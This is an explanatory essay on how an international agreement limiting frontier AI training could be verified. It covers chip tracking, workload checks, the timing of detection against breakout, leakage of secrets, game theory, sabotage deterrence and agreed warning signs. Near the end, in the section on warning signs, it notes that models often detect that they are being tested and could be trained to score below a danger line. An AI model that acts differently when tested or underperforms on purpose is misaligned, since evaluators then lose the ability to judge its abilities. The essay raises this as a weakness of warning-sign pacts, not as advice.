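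The rule gives each side warning of what the other is training but does not restrict what either can train, so it is easier to accept than a cap. It would still require help from other countries that host the relevant chips.

Nuclear verification offers two models for such a rule, and Panda and McKeon (2026) complain in *Trust, but P(verify)* that people working on AI often confuse them. The IAEA checks that material inside a country stays in civilian use, while arms control treaties let governments check each other's compliance with a specific agreement. Daley's rule would need both, because the secretariat would have to account for chips much as the IAEA accounts for plutonium, and the two governments would have to agree on what counts as a breach.

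### What monitors could observe

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Monitors have to check that declared computing is what its owner says it is, and that nobody is doing a large amount of undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres. The table combines this assessment with the one in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

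| Channel | What it could detect | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | Chips that have left a declared site | Inspectors could start counting at once, if admitted; remote location checks need more secure chips |
| Logs made by the chips | Undeclared or falsely described work | Unsolved technical problems and severe security risks |
| Network taps between chips | Data traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Possible to add to existing chips, but needs development and testing |
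| Power meters and other sensors | More computing than the owner declared | As for network taps; also needs a trusted cluster for analysis |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites and false declarations | Nearly ready, but effectiveness is uncertain |
| National intelligence | Any kind of violation | In use already, but effectiveness is uncertain and other countries can't easily check the findings |

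Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips, so monitors could record each chip at the factory. They could then check its approximate location by timing its replies to signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies. Anyone who extracts the key can have another device reply from the permitted location.

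Monitors could check declared work by rerunning parts of it and comparing the results. If a tenth of a declared run is false, rerunning 50 randomly chosen segments would have a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of exposing it, provided each rerun gives a clear answer. But a violator might design code and data to pass the test, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such spoofing among the unsolved problems. The monitors would also need a computing cluster that both sides trust not to leak the code and data being rerun.

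Monitors then have to show that the computing they can't account for is too little for a violation. Suppose there are 200 known data centres with 20,000 AI chips each. In 100 days they supply 400 million chip-days of computing. If monitors can account for 97% of it, the other 3% is 12 million chip-days, which is what 120,000 chips could supply in that time. If the unexplained work were spread evenly, each data centre would have only 600 chips' worth, so no single one would look suspicious.

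A violator could use those scraps only by training one model across many sites, which is difficult because the chips must exchange large amounts of data. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For instance, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside, which could carry answers to users but would be too slow for the data needed for training. Progress in distributed training would weaken that safeguard.

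Both assessments conclude that most of the technical methods need years of work, and this has changed little in the two years since Scher and Thiergart. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, groups the methods by whether they rely on oversight, proofs or infrastructure, and reports that their maturity varies. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. The newer tools would let the data centres reopen.

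They could reopen first for running finished models (inference). Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, explains that monitors could check either that chips run only permitted models or that training stays within agreed limits. Checking training is probably harder, and Daley's rule requires it.

### Finding a run before it finishes

The timing condition from arms control applies here too:

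detection lag + time to respond ≤ breakout time.

The breakout time for a training run is how long a violator needs to train the model and copy it. Daley points out that monitors who discover the run after that time has passed can provide information but no warning.

Suppose a model that would give its owner a dangerous advantage takes 12 million chip-days to train, and a government uses 100,000 chips in secret. Its breakout time is 120 days. If the other government takes 60 days to discover the run and another 30 to confirm the finding and make the violator stop, it has 30 days to spare. These figures and those below are illustrative.

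More efficient algorithms shorten the breakout time. If the same model needs half as much computation, the violator finishes in 60 days instead of 120, which is 30 days before the response takes effect. The violator finishes before the response once the computation needed has fallen by more than a quarter, which would take about five months if efficiency doubled every year.

The same progress can also make the rule irrelevant. Suppose the rule covers training runs of more than 10 million chip-days. If a model that used to need 12 million now needs 6 million, it no longer has to be declared. The two governments could lower the limit, but the rule would then cover more ordinary commercial training, and monitors would have to inspect more places.

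Better monitoring shortens the detection lag. With the more efficient algorithms, cutting the lag from 60 days to 20 would meet the condition again, with 10 days to spare. Governments can also respond faster if they decide the consequences of each kind of breach in advance. Daley suggests tighter inspections or the loss of market access as consequences.

A forecast of a decisive lead changes none of these times. It raises the temptation, which matters because discovery is partly a matter of luck. Let h be the chance that monitors discover the run on any given day, and w the number of days they have, which is the breakout time minus the response time. A successful run gains the violator G, compared with complying, and discovery in time costs it L. The run goes undiscovered with probability (1 − h)ʷ, so the threat of discovery deters it if

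(1 − h)ʷ ≤ L/(G + L).

The table gives the lowest daily chance of discovery that is enough, with the average detection lag it implies.

| Gain from success (G) | 90 days to discover the run | 30 days, after algorithms improve |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the loss | 1.2% (83 days) | 3.6% (28 days) |
| Ten times the loss | 2.6% (38 days) | 7.7% (13 days) |

If algorithms improve and a government also comes to expect a decisive lead, monitors have to be more than six times as likely to notice the training run each day. The calculation leaves out punishment after the run has finished. A violator with a modest lead would still have to fear such punishment, but a truly decisive lead would make it impossible.

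### When better analysis reveals more secrets

Daley's main argument is that better software, which seems the natural way to achieve such rates, could make the agreement harder to reach, because software that finds a prohibited run can also be used to draw conclusions from the records of permitted ones.

A series of reports on total chip use could show how often a laboratory starts new experiments. Records of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing is and how quickly it could mobilize in a crisis. Even a narrow report might reveal when the next model is due if it is combined with power consumption, satellite images, job advertisements and research papers.

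Suppose a government hands over some share of its records. The other side insists on catching at least 50% of violations, and the government will accept leaking at most 40 units of secrets. At first, handing over all the records would reveal every violation and leak 70 units, and handing over a smaller share would reduce both amounts proportionally.

| Software | Share of records needed for detection | Largest share the inspected side accepts |
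|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 57% |
| Detection up by half, leakage doubled | 33% | 29% |
| Detection doubled, leakage up by half | 25% | 38% |

With the original software, the two sides can agree on any share between 50% and 57%. In the second row, the monitor is stronger and needs fewer records, but no agreement is possible. In the third row, the range of possible shares is wider than with the original software. Whether an improvement helps therefore depends on whether it increases the monitor's strength faster than it reduces the number of records needed, or the reverse. Nobody has measured this for real training records.

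Domestic politics can make the problem worse. When one side withholds records, opponents of the agreement in the other country can cite the remaining doubt as a reason to demand a higher standard of proof. Outsiders may struggle to tell which of the opponents' technical objections are sound and which are pretexts.

Monitors may not need to see the records. A sensor used under the INF Treaty checked one feature of a missile and hid the rest, and cryptography might do the same for computing. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true, such as that a run stayed below the limit, without revealing anything else. Scher and Thiergart described a hardware version, in which a secure processor beside each chip compares the chip's memory with the declared work. They thought engineers could design and test one form of it in less than two years and then fit it to existing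 chips.

In the example, such methods reduce leakage without reducing detection. According to Daley, recent work has measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks.

Much work remains before a treaty could rely on such proofs. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, so a monitor free to ask about one limit after another could soon work out the exact size of a run. Daley therefore wants designers to test how much their methods leak when someone repeats queries and combines the answers with other data. A proof also doesn't cover chips that are not connected to the system, and no protocol can control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources. Finally, each side must trust the devices. If the country that designed the chips or processors could have hidden a back door in them, the other may refuse the whole arrangement, however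 little the proofs reveal.

### Would either side want the agreement?

Panda and McKeon observe that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, and the same may be true of AI. Better verification tools can't help if a government would rather race to develop AI than accept limits on it.

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) concludes that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. But *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the two countries in a single-round prisoner's dilemma and finds that they sabotage each other, although both would grow fastest by cooperating.

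In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, restraint is never the better choice. For restraint to be rational, governments must either be able to detect and punish violations or expect racing to be dangerous even for the winner. Suppose each government gets 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. A government that races alone gets 5 if all goes well but −5 if it loses control of its AI. If it puts the chance of losing control at 20%, racing alone is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3, the same as mutual restraint. Above 20%, a government that is sure the other will hold back does better by holding back too, even if nobody could detect a violation, and monitoring serves mainly to reassure it that the other is complying. If it puts the chance at 5%, racing alone is worth 4.5, and only the fear of being caught restrains it.

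So restraint depends partly on how much danger each government forecasts, and the two governments may disagree. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute warned there is no reliable proof that current safety methods will work for more powerful systems. Without such proof, the governments' estimates of the danger could differ widely.

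Forecasts of who will win the race matter as much. Daley accepts that a government expecting a large and lasting lead has no reason to join his agreement, because warning its rival would weaken that lead. Suppose the winner of a race gets 10, the loser gets nothing, racing costs each side 2, and an agreement gives each side 5. A government that thinks it will win with probability x expects 10x − 2 from racing, so it joins only if x is at most 70%.

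If each government thinks it has a 75% chance of winning the race, neither joins the agreement, although they cannot both be right. A forecast that convinced both that their chances were equal would make the agreement attractive, because racing would then be worth only 3 to each. This fits an argument in Lawfare that a truce makes more sense when the race for a powerful military technology is closer.

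If a forecast instead gives one side an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 6 to that side and nothing to the other, so the leader rejects an equal split. An unequal split could still leave both better off, but Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any arrangement that would keep it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to throttle trade to bring about a mutual deal. In the example, that would leave China worse off if it refused, but it would not help persuade the United States to agree if it expected to win.

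Daley's rule avoids part of this difficulty, because a government that declares its runs can keep its lead, though it gives up the advantage of surprise. The rule therefore suits governments that expect their leads to be small or temporary. Recent forecasts of AI progress don't settle whether leads will be either.

#### Sabotage instead of a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals can deter a bid for AI dominance without a treaty. If one state made such a bid, others would sabotage it by cyberattack or, if that failed, by striking data centres. The paper calls this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

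The timing condition still applies, since a rival can't stop a run it hasn't found. Preparing an attack in advance might cut the response time from 30 days to 10, but the attack might start a war and may only delay the violator. If it destroys half of the 100,000 chips on day 60, the remaining 6 million chip-days of work take 120 days instead of 60.

False alarms are also much more dangerous than under a treaty, where the first response to a suspicious signal is an inspection. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is making a secret bid for dominance. Intelligence would raise an alarm in 80% of cases if it were, and in 10% if it were not. After an alarm, the probability of a real bid is

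0.04/(0.04 + 0.095) ≈ 30%.

A state that attacked after every alarm would be wrong seven times out of ten.

Deterrence by sabotage also relies more on forecasting than a treaty does. A treaty can ban undeclared training runs above a certain size, whatever they produce. A saboteur has to judge beforehand which run would give its owner a decisive lead, and the owner has to know where that threshold is to stay below it. If progress comes from better algorithms or from many small sites, neither may recognize the threshold until someone has crossed it. Better intelligence gathering would make the threat more accurate, but a state that learns from it that it is falling behind might attack while it still can.

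#### Warning signs that both sides accept

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes a pact that would not require either country to believe the other's promises. The two would agree on warning signs and on enforceable brakes to apply when those signs appear. Each would still need enough confidence that the other was also bound.

This assumes that both governments can recognize the signs early enough to stop. Knowing where the danger line is can make cooperation much easier, as it did in Barrett and Dannenberg's climate experiments, but cooperation there collapsed when the line's position became too uncertain. A warning sign such as a score on a test of hacking ability may also be too uncertain. Models often detect cues that they are being tested, developers could train them to score below the line, and the two governments could interpret the same result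 differently. A sign that appears only once a model is finished also comes too late, so monitors would have to test models during training.

Physical signs, such as the number of chips in use, are easier to agree on but are a weaker measure of danger. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, objects that counting and capping suits weapons, while AI is a general-purpose technology in which countries compete over chips, factories, talent and energy. Daley concedes part of this. He thinks it is reasonable to monitor training computation for now, because a large run is a visible industrial event, but he does not see it as a permanent measure of what a model can do. Some models already gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question, which requires no new training run to declare.

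The signs would therefore need regular revision, and experts from both sides would need a way to test proposed replacements. Before the treaty banning all nuclear tests, an international Group of Scientific Experts spent twenty years trying out detection methods that later became part of the treaty's verification system. Daley proposes much shorter rounds of joint testing for AI, starting before negotiators commit to positions. If governments are unwilling to take part, the testing could go ahead without them.
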